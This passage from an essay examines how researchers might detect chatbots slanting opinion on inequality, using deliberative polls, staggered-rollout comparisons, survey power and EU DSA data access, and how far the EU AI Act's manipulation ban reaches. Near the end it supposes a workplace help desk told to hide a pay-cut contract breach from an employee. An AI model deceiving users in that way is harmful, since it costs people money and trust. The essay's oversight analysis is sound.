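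New polls could include the right questions, but deliberation might not reveal what poor people would think if nobody influenced them. Organisers decide which facts and experts count as balanced. Poor participants may also defer to confident, better-educated ones, or be motivated to defend the system, as Jost describes. Organisers could test for deference by having low-income people deliberate only with each other in some groups and with richer people in others. If the two kinds of group reached different beliefs, it would be unclear which beliefs a chatbot should match.

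The comparison may be more useful for detecting possible bad influence than for confirming good influence. Hewitt and colleagues accept that an LLM could move opinion in the same direction as deliberation for different reasons. They would be especially concerned if the LLM's effect differed from that of deliberation in a way that benefited the company that made the model. If informed citizens became more critical of untaxed AI profits after deliberating, while users of an AI company's chatbot became less critical, someone should find out why.

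### Tracking whole populations

Companies change their chatbots without running a public trial, but some of those changes could work as natural experiments. Suppose a company introduces a more pro-owner version in one country in March and in a similar country in September. By August, the share of people who call the wealth gap fair has risen from 30% to 33% in the first country and from 30% to 31% in the second. The extra 2 points are an estimate of the new version's effect. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison, and the study of China's new textbooks relied on a similarly staggered introduction.

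The estimate is right only if opinion would have changed equally in both countries without the update. An election or a wave of layoffs in one of them could produce the same 2 points. Several years of earlier surveys would help show whether opinion in the two countries usually moves together. An update that reached many regions on different dates would provide more convincing evidence than one that reached two. Only some people in each country use the chatbot, so the effect on its users would have to be larger than the effect on the national average.

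Chatbot updates often reach all users on the same day, as xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt did. Researchers can then compare opinion before and after, but they have no unaffected group to show how opinion would have changed without the update. If a slant has been present from the start, they can't make the before-and-after comparison either. Comparing heavy users with people who avoid AI doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups differ in age, work and trust in technology. People who avoid chatbots also still read articles written with AI and talk to friends who use it.

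Researchers could pay a random group to stop using chatbots for a few months, as economists have done with Facebook. This would show which effects fade when people stop, but it would miss any beliefs they keep. That limitation would matter most if AI had slowly made inequality seem normal.

Ordinary polls are too small to detect slow changes in opinion. To detect a one-point change near 50% between two independent polls, with the same power and test as before, each poll needs about 39,000 people. Two polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only changes of about 6 points or more. Surveying the same people twice requires fewer people, about 7,800 if their answers on the two occasions have a correlation of 0.8. Even then, the survey would not show whether AI caused the change.

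### Access to company data in the EU

Companies can already run experiments that outsiders can't, because they routinely test a new version on some users before giving it to everyone. The EU's Digital Services Act may give researchers access to some of the data from these tests. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so in late 2026 researchers could not yet use them to demand ChatGPT's data.

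Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two kinds of access to data. Those approved by a national regulator can request non-public data to study "systemic risks," such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can also get data that is already publicly accessible on the service. The non-public data matters more for studying inequality, because it might include records of when different versions reached different users, or how often people ask about wages.

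It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. A researcher would also have to persuade the regulator that a gradual change in beliefs about inequality is a systemic risk, perhaps because it affects public debate.

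Approval has been slow for other services. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* describes a request for TikTok data that researchers submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected it in February 2026. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* still described efforts to launch the first requests.

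Accounts from September 2026 disagree about whether anyone had gained access to non-public data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had not approved any requests. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI search summaries.

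Applicants need detailed plans for protecting data, must be free of commercial interests, and must apply separately for each service. They don't have to be based in the EU. The European Commission (2025) explains that the right covers only services it has designated, and designation generally requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The claims handler's help desk would not qualify, but she and her colleagues could give researchers copies of their own conversations if their employer's rules allowed it.

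### When influence counts as illegal manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative uses of AI. Hewitt and colleagues mention it as one reason for developers to measure how their models influence people. The ban covers techniques that work outside a person's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It applies when these techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

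A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "social or economic situation." This could protect many disadvantaged people, but it also applies only if the AI materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A change in what people consider fair would rarely meet these conditions by itself, because the bans are about behaviour and harm. A chatbot could probably argue lawfully that the owners deserved their gains if it did so openly and truthfully, even if it convinced millions of people. A mild slant in default answers would also be hard to challenge, since no one could easily show which of a particular user's decisions it had changed.

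The help desk could be a stronger case if the employer told it to hide that the pay cut breached the claims handler's contract, and she gave up a claim for thousands of euros as a result. A court could then examine a deceptive technique, a decision and a financial loss. If the help desk told her only true things and she came to believe the cut was fair, her lawyer would have much less to show the court.
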